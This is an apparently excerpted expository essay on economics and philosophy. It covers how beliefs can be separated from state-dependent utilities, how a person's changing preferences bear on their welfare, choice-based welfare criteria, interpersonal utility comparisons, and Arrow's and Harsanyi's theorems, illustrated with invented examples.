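### Questions about impossible choices

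In the early 1980s Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed supplementing the record of a person's choices with hypothetical preferences. Baccelli explains the simplest version, by Karni and Schmeidler, in which a person ranks lotteries whose outcomes each combine a prize with a state. Because the lotteries have stated probabilities, the person's own beliefs about the states don't affect the ranking.

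An observer could ask Ana to compare four situations: a hot day with or without water, and a cool day with or without it. Suppose she says that a cool day without water would be as good as a hot day with a 50% chance of having water, and that a cool day with water would be as good as a hot day with a 75% chance of having it. If a hot day scores 0 without water and 100 with it, a cool day scores 50 without water and 75 with it. Water therefore adds 100 points to a hot day and 25 to a cool one.

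The observer then looks at her actual bets. She is indifferent between a bottle delivered if it is cool and a one-in-four chance of a bottle delivered if it is hot. The first is worth 25 points times her probability of cool weather, and the second is worth a quarter of 100 points times her probability of hot weather. The two values are equal only if she thinks cool and hot weather are equally likely.

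Karni, Schmeidler and Vind's 1983 version requires less, because the person only has to say what they would choose if they held a different set of beliefs, which the observer picks. According to *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, the resulting probabilities can depend on which beliefs the observer arbitrarily picks, so they may not be unique. Karni and Schmeidler's version guarantees a unique answer, but it requires comparisons between a hot day and a cool day, which nobody can offer Ana as a choice. Similarly, the husband in Aumann's example would have to compare receiving $100 with his wife alive and receiving nothing with his wife dead.

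Many economists accept only choices as evidence of preference, but Baccelli concludes that they must accept other evidence if they want a complete solution. Even if the questions are meaningful, projection bias may distort the answers. If Ana answered the questions while thirsty and placed her bets while full of water, the observer would divide one set of utilities by another and get her beliefs wrong.

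### Acting on the state

Drèze looked for a solution using only the choices people make when they can influence which state occurs, which economists call moral hazard. In one of his examples, an archer who stands to win $100 by missing a target can miss on purpose. This seems to make his beliefs harder to infer, since his chance of missing depends on the bet. In Drèze's *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, a person chooses an act and, at the same time, a strategy that nobody else observes. One sign that people can influence the state is that they want to know early which bet they hold. If a coin toss will decide between two bets, the archer wants the toss to happen before he shoots, while someone who cannot affect the outcome doesn't mind when it happens.

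Ana can't change the weather, but she can make it less likely that she arrives thirsty by keeping to the shade. Suppose the two states are "thirsty" and "not thirsty", and her chance of thirst is 0.5 with one bet and 0.3 with another that pays her to stay cool. The rival description turned a probability of 0.5 into 0.8 by multiplying one probability by 1.6 and the other by 0.4. Applied to 0.3 and 0.7, the same factors give 0.48 and 0.28. These can't be the probabilities of the only two states, because they add up to 0.76 instead of 1.

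No other pair of factors works either. If a rival description multiplies the two probabilities by a and b, the results must add up to one for both bets:

0.5a + 0.5b = 1

0.3a + 0.7b = 1

The only solution is a = b = 1, which leaves her probabilities unchanged. Baccelli proves more generally that the beliefs are unique if the person's acts lead to as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states. The proof assumes that influencing the state has no downside of its own for the person, although walking in the shade may well mean a longer route. It also assumes that the value of a prize in a given state does not depend on which act produced it. If it did, the factors could differ from bet to bet and the equations would no longer rule anything out.

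Drèze and Rustichini (2000), in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, find that when people have only limited influence over the state, their choices only partly identify their beliefs. When people have no influence, as with the husband in the waiting room, their choices do not identify their beliefs at all, and Drèze and Rustichini suggest using hypothetical preferences instead.

Baccelli replies that influence is not necessary. The two equations require Ana's probabilities to change from one bet to another, and this can happen for other reasons. Suppose she thinks only that the chance of a hot day is between 0.3 and 0.5, and cautiously judges each bet by the probability in that range that is worst for it. She then takes the chance of a hot day to be 0.3 for a bet that pays if it is hot and 0.5 for one that pays if it is cool. The same equations apply, and they identify her range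 of probabilities even though she has no control over the weather.

This success is narrow because it depends on Ana no longer maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities. For people who still maximise it that way, Baccelli agrees that choices alone cannot separate beliefs from utilities unless those people can influence the state. Even in Ana's case, the range from 0.3 to 0.5 may reflect her dislike of uncertainty as well as her beliefs, so the observer has separated her beliefs from her utilities but perhaps not from that dislike.

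### Bets on something that does not matter

Another approach gives a person new information and observes how their choices change. Tsakas credits Jay Lu with a method of this kind in 2019 and considers it promising. It may require very many choices, though, because it relies on how often a person picks each option under different kinds of information. Karni has combined information with influence. In his method, people receive a signal and then choose both a bet and an action that affects the state.

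Tsakas's own method uses a second uncertain event, which he calls a proxy. Suppose the paralysed man joins a trial that gives him either a new drug or a placebo, with equal probability. His wife knows the odds but not which he got. She cares greatly whether he recovers, but once she knows the outcome, she doesn't care which treatment he had. The observer can therefore offer her one set of bets on the treatment that counts only if he recovers, and another that counts only if he doesn't. Within each set, she compares money with money in the same state, so the value of money cancels out.

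Suppose these bets show that she would put the chance of a placebo at 20% if he recovered and at 60% if he did not. Write r for her overall probability that he recovers during the trial. Since she knows that the chance of a placebo is 50%,

0.2r + 0.6(1 − r) = 0.5

so r is 0.25. The probability that he both gets the placebo and recovers is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Dividing by the 0.5 chance of a placebo gives a 10% chance of recovery on the placebo. This is what she believed about his recovery before anyone mentioned a trial.

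The method uses only real bets and doesn't require her to influence anything. It also works for events that have already happened, provided she doesn't know the outcome. It still needs an assumption that the bets can't confirm, which is that the treatment doesn't matter to her once she knows the result. A drug with nasty side effects would violate this assumption. Tsakas compares the proxy to an instrumental variable in statistics, where a researcher replaces an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend. If no trial is available, the observer could tell her that a doctor has predicted a recovery, but that there is a 50% chance the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions are worthless.

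The wife has to reason well about conditional probabilities, and small slips can matter. If her bets implied 25% instead of 20%, the observer would put her belief in his recovery at 14% instead of 10%. The error grows if she thinks the drug has little effect, because both of her answers are then close to 50% and a small slip in either is large compared with the difference between them. If she thinks the drug has no effect, the observer cannot infer her belief this way.

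### What the choices still show

The three descriptions of Ana assign her different beliefs but the same wants within each state. In hot weather, water is worth four times as much to her as bread, and in cool weather half as much. Baccelli shows that in any state that affects a person's choices, every description gives the same ranking of prizes and the same ranking of the differences between them. The descriptions differ in how much a bottle of water does for Ana on a hot day compared with a cool one. It could be four times as much, the same amount or eight times as much.

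Other evidence can sometimes fill this gap. If Ana takes her probabilities from a weather forecast of 50%, the observer can divide each product by the known probability to recover her utility. Her choices can also reveal the comparison directly when she is certain to experience both states, as in the mountain hut. The husband in Aumann's example has no such choice, since he will live through only one outcome of the operation. Comparing what water is worth to Ana with what it is worth to Ben is the same mathematical problem, and no one's choices can reveal the answer directly because nobody lives both lives.

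## Which of a person's rankings counts as their good

Many economists and some philosophers hold that people are better off the more they get what they prefer. Ana prefers different things at different times, so before adding her welfare to Ben's, anyone who holds this view has to decide which of her preferences count, even if they know everything she believes and wants in every state.

### When each ranking is right for its own moment

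For ordinary thirst and hunger, the ranking that counts is clearly the one the person will have when they eat or drink. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes someone who likes lemon sorbet at the start of the week and dark chocolate ice cream at the end. If a friend asks on Monday which flavour to deliver on Friday, the person should ask for chocolate, even though lemon is more appealing on Monday. The person wants the pleasure of eating all week, and only the flavour that provides it changes. Pettigrew's brother jokingly relied on his current ranking instead when he refused to learn to like broccoli because he would then end up eating something he hated.

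Ana's rankings fit together in the same way. When she is thirsty, she does not object to eating bread later, when she is hungry, because she wants water only while she is thirsty. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, contrasts such wants with ideals, which are not conditional on the person continuing to hold them. Someone who wants to be honest and healthy in old age wants this even for a future in which they have become dishonest and lazy.

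Conflicts between unconditional wants are harder to resolve. Pettigrew gives the example of Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to donate 10% of his payments to effective charities once he retires. He would like to sign up, which he could not reverse, but he knows that by then he will prefer to give the money to his children. He disagrees with his later self about what to do with the same money, even though he correctly predicts what he will want.

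A state can also distort someone's judgment. Bill has been an atheist all his life and has valued facing death without religious comfort. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. His values may have changed, or fear may be making him act against them.

### Counting only the wants of the moment

One rule is to score each moment of a life by how well it matches what the person wants at that moment, and add up the scores. This gives the right answer for ice cream, water and bread. It implies that Fernando should not sign, since by the time the money arrives he will want it for his children.

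The first of Pettigrew's two objections concerns Chinara, who is thinking of writing a novel. While writing it, she would care a great deal about having written one, but she expects to stop caring once it is finished. She would never have the finished book while she still wanted it, so under the rule the book adds nothing to her good. Yet it seems rational to work towards something one values now.

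The other objection concerns Aneri, who can become a conservation officer or a police officer. Conservation work would suit her present values fairly well. Police work would make her care much more about conformity, and would suit her new values very slightly better than conservation work suits her present ones. The rule requires her to join the police. Pettigrew doubts that a person really values something if she would give up that value for a slightly better fit.

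In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Bykvist defends a similar rule for choices that shape what people want. The example is a person who would prefer to be single if married and married if single. Bykvist judges each possible life by the attitude of the self who would live it. If the married self would like married life more than the single self would like single life, marriage is better, whatever either self thinks of the alternative.

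This can overrule a preference the person would have either way. Suppose Ana can stay in the city or move to the coast. Positive numbers mean she likes a life, and negative numbers mean she dislikes it. The numbers come from one of Bykvist's cases, but the story is invented.

| | Her attitude to life in the city | Her attitude to life on the coast |
|---|---|---|
| If she stays in the city | 0 | −2 |
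| If she moves to the coast | 8 | 6 |

Ana would prefer the city wherever she lived. Bykvist still concludes that the coast is better for her, because she would like her life there and would be indifferent to her life in the city. It is odd to advise a choice that she would regret. Bykvist replies that Ana's attitude of 6 is toward her life on the coast as a whole, so it already includes any regret.

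There is also a problem with the more natural principle that one life is better than another if the person would prefer it while living either. Suppose Ana has three possible lives, A, B and C, and would rank them like this:

- living A: C, then A, then B
- living B: A, then B, then C
- living C: B, then C, then A.

A person might prefer life A to life B whichever of the two she lived, and might prefer B to C and C to A in the same way. Each ranking she could have is consistent. But if one life is better than another whenever she would prefer it in both, then A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, so this principle picks out no best life.

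Bykvist assumes that a person's attitudes stay constant throughout each possible life. His argument therefore applies to Aneri only with some simplification, and it does not settle Fernando's disagreement with his retired self.

### Wants that have passed

When he was young, the philosopher Derek Parfit wanted above all to be a poet. Richard Hare, as a small boy, wanted to drive a railway engine. Both later asked whether a want like this gives a person any reason to act once it has gone. Richard Brandt thought it doesn't, and that we would find it strange if someone based a decision partly on what he wanted ten years earlier. But in *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) describes a most prudent life as one spent coordinating and satisfying past, present and future desires as well as possible.

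Parfit and James Griffin used a case like Bill's against Brandt. If past wants don't count, Bill should call the priest, and many people find this hard to accept. Brandt suggested ignoring Bill's new desire because it is not "ideal". Pettigrew points out that Brandt would then be ignoring both the old wants and the new one, which leaves Bill with nothing to guide him.

Pettigrew thinks that Bill is still an atheist and that terror has interrupted the usual connection between his values and his actions. If so, calling the priest would go against what he values now, and the case doesn't show that past wants matter. Pettigrew compares Bill with Brenda, an atheist who converts after days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured on the way home. Few people would object to her calling a priest. This explanation is plausible, but anyone who judges welfare by choices alone can't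 distinguish the two cases, because Bill and Brenda make the same choice.

Pettigrew's own argument for giving weight to past wants rests on the sacrifices past selves made. In Pettigrew's example, Blandine spent years preparing for a life in music, practising instead of seeing friends and studying so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and she now wants to study physics. Her earlier work won her the university place, so it seems reasonable for her to give some weight to the aims behind it, much as a student might consider the hopes of a dead grandmother who set aside her own interests to teach her. This assumes that we can benefit people who no longer exist, which Pettigrew thinks we can do by bringing about what they valued. *Prudence and past selves* (2017) also argues that past selves can benefit, and that traditional accounts of prudence have difficulty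 accommodating this.

Even if this is right, it doesn't apply to temporary states such as thirst. When Ana was thirsty on Monday, she gave up nothing for the sake of Tuesday's lunch, so Monday's thirst is no reason for her to drink water with that lunch.

Brandt used the oddity of past wants to argue against utilitarians who aim to maximise the satisfaction of desires. He also held that once desires change, there is no coherent total to maximise. Suppose that for the thirty years before he retires, Fernando wants his money to go to charity, and for the twenty years after, he wants it to go to his children. If we count years of wanting, the money should go to charity. If we count only what he wants when the money is paid, it should go to his children. The idea of satisfying desires doesn't determine which count to use. But then there are too many possible totals rather than none, and a further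 principle might let us choose between them.

### Pettigrew's weighted sum

Pettigrew proposes that people make decisions using a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves:

U(x) = α₁U₁(x) + α₂U₂(x) + … + αₙUₙ(x)

Here U₁ is the utility function of the first self, α₁ is the weight it gets, and the weights add up to 1. If the outcome is uncertain, the person uses their present beliefs to calculate the expected value of U. Pettigrew averages the selves' utilities because a later self could fairly complain if a decision ignored its values. He does not average their beliefs, because all the selves want accurate ones and the present self can take account of any evidence about the others.

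Here is an invented version of Fernando's decision.

| | Money to charity | Money to his children |
|---|---|---|
| Utility to Fernando now | 8 | 3 |
| Utility to Fernando when retired | 2 | 6 |
| Average with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Average with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 | 4.4 | 4.8 |

Fernando should sign if his present self's weight is above 4/9 (about 0.44), and not otherwise. Following Parfit, Pettigrew thinks that a self deserves more weight the more closely it is connected to the present one, for example through shared memories, beliefs and values. But once Fernando retires, he will be closer to his retired self. He could then take the same kind of average with different weights and conclude that he should never have signed. He can use the proposal to decide what to do at each age, but it doesn't give him one ranking for his whole life.

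Pettigrew argues for averaging on the grounds that a compromise should be no further from the selves than necessary. Suppose a compromise assigns utilities of 4 to charity and 2.5 to the children. If we plot each pair of utilities as a point on a graph, this compromise is 4.03 units from each of Fernando's selves, while the equal average is only 3.35 units from each. The weighted averages are the points on the straight line between the two selves, and for any point off that line, some point on it is closer to both. This argument favours an average over other compromises, but it doesn't determine which one.

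The result also depends on how we scale the selves' utilities relative to each other. If we doubled the retired Fernando's numbers, equal weights would favour his children, by 7.5 to 6. One possible fix is to set every self's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Pettigrew rejects this because if a man kept imagining worse tortures, the worst outcome on his scale would get worse, and his utility from an ice cream would keep rising.

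Pettigrew prefers to match differences in utility. Suppose Aneri now gives a utility of 4 to being a police officer and eating chocolate ice cream, and 3 to being a police officer and eating vanilla. She judges that joining the police would raise the value of the first outcome to her by the same amount that chocolate now adds over vanilla, so her later self's utility for that outcome is 5. A similar judgment about another outcome gives a second number on the later self's scale. Two points are enough to fix a scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for Celsius.

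Aneri's decision requires a common zero as well as a common unit. Her police officer self will exist only if she joins, so adding 10 to all of that self's utilities would count in favour of joining. Adding 10 to all of the retired Fernando's utilities would make no difference to his decision, because he will retire whether or not he signs.

Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable to expect people to make such judgments. They seem easiest for someone who has already changed and remembers both sets of values. But Aneri has to make them before she joins, when she is likely to be wrong about what she will want later.

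### Better-informed and calmer preferences

Another approach is to decide which preferences should count. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) distinguishes three versions of the view that welfare consists in getting what one prefers. The preferences that count might be the ones people actually have, the ones they can form with accurate information and careful judgment, or the ones they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities.

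Actual preferences can rest on simple mistakes. If Ana packs water for the train because she wrongly expects to be thirsty, satisfying that preference does not help her. But the ideal version moves too far from the person's actual preferences. Don Loeb, whom Fumagalli quotes, objects that a person's fully informed counterpart would be so different that its motivations might have no bearing on that person's good. Fumagalli defends the middle version, which allows preferences to be partly uninformed and even partly inconsistent. Somebody then has to decide how much information is enough, and Fumagalli accepts that the standard may vary with the person and the choice.

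Information helps resolve a conflict between a person's rankings only if ignorance caused it. With more information Ana would pack bread, but Fernando already knows what he will want, so it wouldn't help him. Bykvist points out more generally that a person's possible selves may have different ideals even when all of them know all the facts. A theorist could guarantee agreement by defining ideal desires as desires for whatever is objectively good, but then the desires would contribute nothing to the theory.

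Perhaps preferences formed calmly should take priority over those formed while hungry or afraid. This works for Bill and for people who wish they wanted something else. Pettigrew enjoys reality television and spy fiction but would prefer to enjoy Handel and Virginia Woolf. But he doubts that wants about wants have special authority. When they conflict with a person's other wants, the person could resolve the conflict by changing either. Both may also change together, as when someone becomes a parent and is glad to have become someone who likes it.

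Judging calmly also has drawbacks. Economists who study self-control disagree about whether people choose best in advance, when temptation is weak, or in the moment, when they can feel what the reward is worth. A state that makes some considerations more vivid can distort a person's judgment, but it can also improve it, as exercise may have done for the gym-goers who thought about the lost hikers.

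### A ranking that never overrules a choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid deciding which preferences are the true ones. They rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the conditions. They write this as x P\* y. Suppose Ana's options are water, bread and a pebble:

| On offer | Her choice when thirsty | Her choice when hungry |
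|---|---|---|
| Water, bread | Water | Bread |
| Water, pebble | Water | Water |
| Bread, pebble | Bread | Bread |
| Water, bread, pebble | Water | Bread |

Her choice between water and bread changes with her state, so P\* does not rank one above the other. P\* still ranks both above the pebble, because she never takes the pebble when she could have either.

The ranking cannot be circular. Suppose that water ranked above bread, bread above soup and soup above water. If Ana were offered all three, she could not choose any of them, because each ranks below another that is available. But she must choose something, so such a ranking is impossible. The proof assumes that she could face any finite menu and would always pick at least one item from it, which might be "nothing" if that is on the menu.

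Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any ranking that makes more comparisons than P\* will sometimes overrule a choice. In simple cases like this one, where Ana could face every menu in either state and has a consistent ranking within each, P\* places x above y exactly when both of her rankings do. Pettigrew's method can decide between Fernando's two selves, but it needs weights and a common scale. P\* needs neither, but it leaves the choice between charity and children undecided.

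Requiring agreement among all the selves also avoids Bykvist's circle. The principle that led to the circle compared lives A and B using only the preferences of the selves who would live A or B. P\* also counts the self who would live C, who prefers B to A, so it does not rank A and B. The same is true of the other pairs.

Before using P\*, an analyst has to decide which conditions are part of the options. Bernheim and Rangel call the rest ancillary conditions, which may affect what people choose but should not affect how a planner evaluates the result. In the table, thirst and hunger count as ancillary. Bernheim and Rangel would not classify them that way, because they regard hunger as relevant to welfare. They would define each option by what Ana gets in each state. "Water when thirsty and bread when hungry" would then rank above the reverse, and the gap would disappear.

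They suggest imagining that someone else makes the choice. If Ben packed for Ana's train journey, she would still be hungry on the train, so that hunger is part of the outcome. Her thirst while packing would no longer matter, so it is ancillary. If she would pack water when thirsty and bread otherwise, P\* does not rank water against bread for the train.

Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to fill such gaps by discarding choices that rest on a misunderstanding. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left before stepping into the road because they expect traffic from that side, so an analyst can disregard that choice when judging what they prefer. Wrong forecasts count as misunderstandings too. If there were evidence that Ana packs water because she misjudges what she will want, an analyst could ignore the choices she makes when thirsty and rank bread higher.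 This evidence can be difficult to get. In the snack experiment, some of the workers who were full may have predicted their hunger correctly and disapproved of chocolate anyway.

Other ways of filling the gaps work less well. An analyst could follow the choice Ana makes most often, but if she takes water nine times in ten, this may only mean that she is usually thirsty. Bernheim and Rangel add that a person may decide best under rare conditions. Asking Ana which of her choices should stand doesn't help either, because her answer would also be a choice made in one state or another.

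### Looking for the rational chooser

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) objects to the practice of correcting people's choices for errors and treating what remains as their true preferences. In one experiment the paper discusses, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Others, who were given the mug and then asked whether they would sell it, valued it at a median of $7.12. Being given a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but this doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

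Infante and colleagues make the same point about the office snacks. The time of day when someone chooses is not a good reason to want a different snack at a fixed time next week, but that doesn't show whether the apple or the chocolate bar was the right choice. They argue that economists who claim to know the answer imagine a fully rational person inside the actual one, whose consistent wants would emerge if psychology did not get in the way. Nobody has explained how this inner person would reason or why the reasoning would produce consistent wants. Infante and colleagues accept that some errors are clear, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity.

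The objection is weaker for Ana's train journey than for the mugs. Once she is hungry on the train, she can say which item she wants, and we can compare this with what she packed. Her mistake was to predict wrongly what she would want in that later state, so we can identify it without imagining a perfectly rational Ana. There is no similar later moment at which we could check the right price of a mug.

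In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden applies the criticism to Bernheim and Rangel. He accepts that their method of comparing choices requires no inner rational agent, but argues that they reintroduce one when they discard choices as mistaken. In an experiment Bernheim worked on, people valued investments described by either the final payout or the rate of return. Some people who did not understand compound interest valued the same investment differently under the two descriptions, and the researchers treated the value given for the payout description as correct. Sugden compares the descriptions to two languages, neither more correct than the other. That comparison seems too even-handed if people invest to have money to spend, since the payout description directly states how much they will have.

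The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who had endorsed correcting preferences in this way, responded to Infante and colleagues. Their rejoinder, *'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), acknowledged that he did not fully endorse the approach they were criticising. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that economists can correct preferences without imagining an inner reasoner if they rely on structural rationality (whether a person's preferences fit together) rather than procedural rationality (how the person reasons).

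Thoma (2020) agrees that Sugden's critique of much recent work is powerful but thinks it need not apply to preferences that a person would reach by well-informed reasoning from their present interests. Sugden replies that people's sense of what matters to them may shift with the context as much as their choices do. If so, informed reasoning could start from different interests in the afternoon than after lunch, and reach different conclusions. This does not rule out Fumagalli's informed preferences, because they need not be fully consistent. But if they are inconsistent, they may not settle the cases in which a person's wants conflict.

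### Judging by opportunities

Sugden's alternative is to judge an economy by what it gives people the opportunity to choose, without asking which of their preferences are the true ones. In the model in *The Opportunity Criterion* (Sugden 2004), rational traders compete for profit by dealing with consumers whose preferences may be incoherent, and the economy still satisfies the criterion in equilibrium.

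Sugden illustrates the idea with a thirty-year-old choosing a pension. At eighty, they may want to take a world cruise, pay for care or leave money to a home for stray dogs. A larger pension is better in any of these cases, other things being equal, so the thirty-year-old can choose well without knowing which of these they will want. Similarly, a kitchen that offers Ana both water and bread is better than one that offers only water, and the cook does not need to know whether she is thirsty.

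The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the kind of lives people are able to have matters most. The dealer who swapped Ana's bread for water and back gave her an extra option each time, but she ended up with the same bread and less money. Sugden answers this kind of objection by saying that the criterion is meant for citizens deciding what they want from markets and governments, not for an outside judge of how well their lives are going. A citizen who expected to meet such dealers might still want some protection from them.

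More options can also make choosing harder. Bernheim and Rangel imagine someone who picks strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. *Taking psychology seriously* calls Sugden's proposal a step in the right direction but argues that it does not draw enough on psychology.

The criterion is also hard to apply when neither set of options contains the other. If a kitchen can offer only water or only bread, the cook can't choose between them by asking which gives more opportunity. Money often avoids this problem. Ana doesn't have to predict her thirst if the train has a buffet car and she has two dollars to spend there.

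## Adding up welfare across people

Suppose the cook can serve either water or bread, but not both, to two people. Ana is thirsty and Ben is hungry.

| | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both get water | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both get bread | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Bread has the higher total but, as with the relief van, rescaling one person's numbers can reverse the result without changing any of that person's choices. Tripling Ana's numbers makes water win by 3 to 2, and water wins with any multiplier above two.

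To use the total, the cook has to know how Ana's gain from water compares with Ben's gain from bread. In *Aggregating extended preferences* (2016), Greaves and Lederman call this a comparison of units. They distinguish it from a comparison of levels, such as the observation that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave. We compare units when we say that the gap between those two was larger than the gap between a child who gets an extra scoop of ice cream and one who doesn't. A sum needs only units, because adding 10 to all of Ana's numbers would raise both totals equally and wouldn't change which is larger.

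### What observation can settle

Around 1930, many English economists thought they could compare welfare across people on a large scale. An extra pound matters less to people the richer they are, so a rich person who gives up a pound seems to lose less than a poor person gains. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Lionel Robbins (1932) objected that this goes beyond the law of diminishing marginal utility, which compares how much a first and a tenth loaf matter to the same person, not to different people.

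Robbins imagined two observers who disagree about whether A prefers one good to another at certain prices. They can settle this by asking A, or by offering A both goods at those prices and watching which one A chooses. But if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, asking won't help, because A and B may each claim to get more. Robbins said that testing their blood "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction". If a man insisted that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as members of a lower caste, Robbins thought we could call him hateful but could not prove him wrong.

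Robbins thought people could still defend taxing the rich more heavily on grounds of convenience or moral obligation, but not as a finding of economics. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), a reprint of a 1938 comment, he described the practical implications of his disagreement with the economist Roy Harrod as "very slender".

Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, blames views like this on logical positivism, the doctrine that only statements people can verify by observation have meaning. Taken literally, the doctrine makes it meaningless to ask whether the subject of an experiment has feelings. Pearce argues that how well off someone is under a given arrangement is a fact about the world, even if other people find it hard to discover. This is a good reply to the claim that comparisons must be value judgments, but it is less help to the cook, who needs some evidence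 of what the facts are.

Jevons wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, and that nobody could discover this if the difference were the same in every respect. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, accepts that evidence alone doesn't determine how people's utilities compare, but denies that this makes comparison impossible. He compares the problem to translation. In W. V. Quine's example, a speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and a translator could make either fit by adjusting the rest of the dictionary. People can still translate because long-standing conventions favour one dictionary over the other.

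If Ana and Ben behave alike and their faces, pulses and brains respond alike, the evidence fits both the possibility that they feel alike and the possibility that Ana feels everything a thousand times more strongly. List thinks we can choose between these possibilities without being arbitrary if we assume a fixed link between utility and something observable, or if we give moral significance to certain states of affairs.

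A fixed link is a reasonable assumption for thirst. The same kinds of organs and nerves produce thirst in Ana and Ben, so anyone who claims a thousandfold difference between them, or a tenfold difference between castes, should be able to suggest a cause. But shared physiology is much weaker evidence against a twofold or threefold difference, and a factor of two decides the outcome in the cook's case.

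### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether a group could do without these comparisons and rank its options using only each person's ranking. He wanted a rule that always produces a complete and transitive ranking and meets four conditions:

- **Universal domain:** The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Pareto principle:** If everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
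- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** How the group ranks x against y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
- **Nondictatorship:** There is no person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that if there are at least three options, no such rule exists for any finite group of two or more people.

Majority voting is one example of how the conditions conflict. Suppose Ana, Ben and their friend Cleo vote on water, bread and a blanket. Ana ranks them in that order, Ben ranks bread first, then the blanket, then water, and Cleo ranks the blanket first, then water, then bread. Water beats bread, bread beats the blanket, and the blanket beats water, each by two votes to one, so majority voting produces a circular ranking.

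Giving each option 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third always produces a ranking, but it violates independence. Suppose only Ana and Ben vote. Ana ranks water, bread, blanket, and Ben ranks bread, water, blanket, so water and bread tie with 3 points each. If Ben moves the blanket up to second place, bread still has 3 points but water drops to 2. Bread now wins, although neither voter has changed how they rank water against bread.

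Pearce thinks the group was right to take Ben's blanket into account. If Ben ranks another option between bread and water, this is some evidence that he cares more about the difference between them. It isn't conclusive because, as Amartya Sen pointed out, many options can fall between two that a person values almost equally, and none between two that he values very differently. Pearce imagines an observer who ranks options for the group and knows only people's rankings. The observer treats everyone alike, agrees with them whenever they are unanimous, and follows the standard rules of rational choice under uncertainty. Arrow's theorem implies that this observer must violate independence. Pearce concludes that the theorem shows how much useful information independence excludes.

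Even full rankings don't show how much is at stake for each person. In another of Pearce's examples, four of five kindergarten children prefer x to y, and the fifth prefers y to x. Option x looks better until we learn, with no change in any child's ranking, that it gives the four children 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000 and leaves the fifth to die of a treatable illness. Pearce admits that this new information is about the options, not the preferences, but the example works just as well if we learn only that four children hardly care and the fifth would be devastated.

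List sets out what kinds of information would let a rule meet Arrow's conditions:

| What the rule can use | Can it meet the conditions? |
|---|---|
| Each person's ranking | No |
| The relative size of each person's own differences in utility | No |
| Comparisons of levels between people | Yes |
| Comparisons of differences between people | Yes |
| A zero point that means the same for everyone | Yes |

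If the group could compare utility levels between people, for example, it could choose whatever is best for the worst-off person, and if it could compare differences in utility, it could add up gains and losses. Measuring Ana's utility more precisely on her own scale doesn't help. Arrow's theorem would apply even if she were never thirsty, because it requires only that people's rankings can differ from one another, not that anyone's state changes.

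### Harsanyi's weighted sum

John Harsanyi took a different route in 1955 by considering how people and groups rank lotteries. He assumed that everyone accepts the same probabilities, that each person's preferences follow expected utility theory, and that the group's preferences do too. He also assumed a version of the Pareto principle: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group, and if everyone prefers one, the group prefers it. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

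W(x) = a₁U₁(x) + a₂U₂(x) + … + aₙUₙ(x)

One can always add a constant, and no weight needs to be negative. If the group must also prefer a lottery that some people prefer and nobody opposes, every weight can be positive.

The cook's problem shows why the rule has to be a sum. Because the group is indifferent whenever everyone in it is, its utility can depend only on Ana's and Ben's utilities. Suppose the cook tosses a coin to choose between water for both and bread for both. Ana's expected utility is 0.5 and Ben's is 1, each halfway between what they would get from water and from bread. The group also follows expected utility, so its value for the coin toss must be halfway between its values for water and bread. If the group multiplied people's utilities instead of adding them, water and bread would each be worth 0, but the coin toss would be worth 0.5 when it should also be worth 0. The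 same reasoning applies to any lottery, and only a weighted sum, with or without an added constant, gives the right value for all of them.

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that groups should care about fairness. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally thirsty and there is one glass of water. If we add up their welfare with equal weights, tossing a coin for the glass is no better than handing it to Ana. Many people think the toss is better because it gives Ben a chance. A defender of Harsanyi can count "Ana gets the water after a fair toss" as a separate outcome, but this is another redescription and needs the same limits on which differences may count.

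Another objection is that W may not add up welfare at all. If Ana is indifferent between bread for certain and an even chance of water or nothing, her utility for bread is halfway between her utilities for water and for nothing. Perhaps bread would do her half as much good as water, or perhaps she just dislikes taking risks. Greaves and Lederman (2016) note in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* that Sen and the economist John Weymark have both disputed inferring amounts of well-being from such utilities.

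State-dependent wants do not damage the theorem, because an outcome can include the states people are in. Take Ana's utilities from the packing example, where water is worth 4 to her on a hot day and 1 on a cool one, and bread is worth 1 and 2. Ben is hungry in any weather, so water is worth 0 to him and bread 2. With equal weights, the totals are:

| | Hot day | Cool day |
|---|---|---|
| Both get water | 4 + 0 = 4 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
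| Both get bread | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

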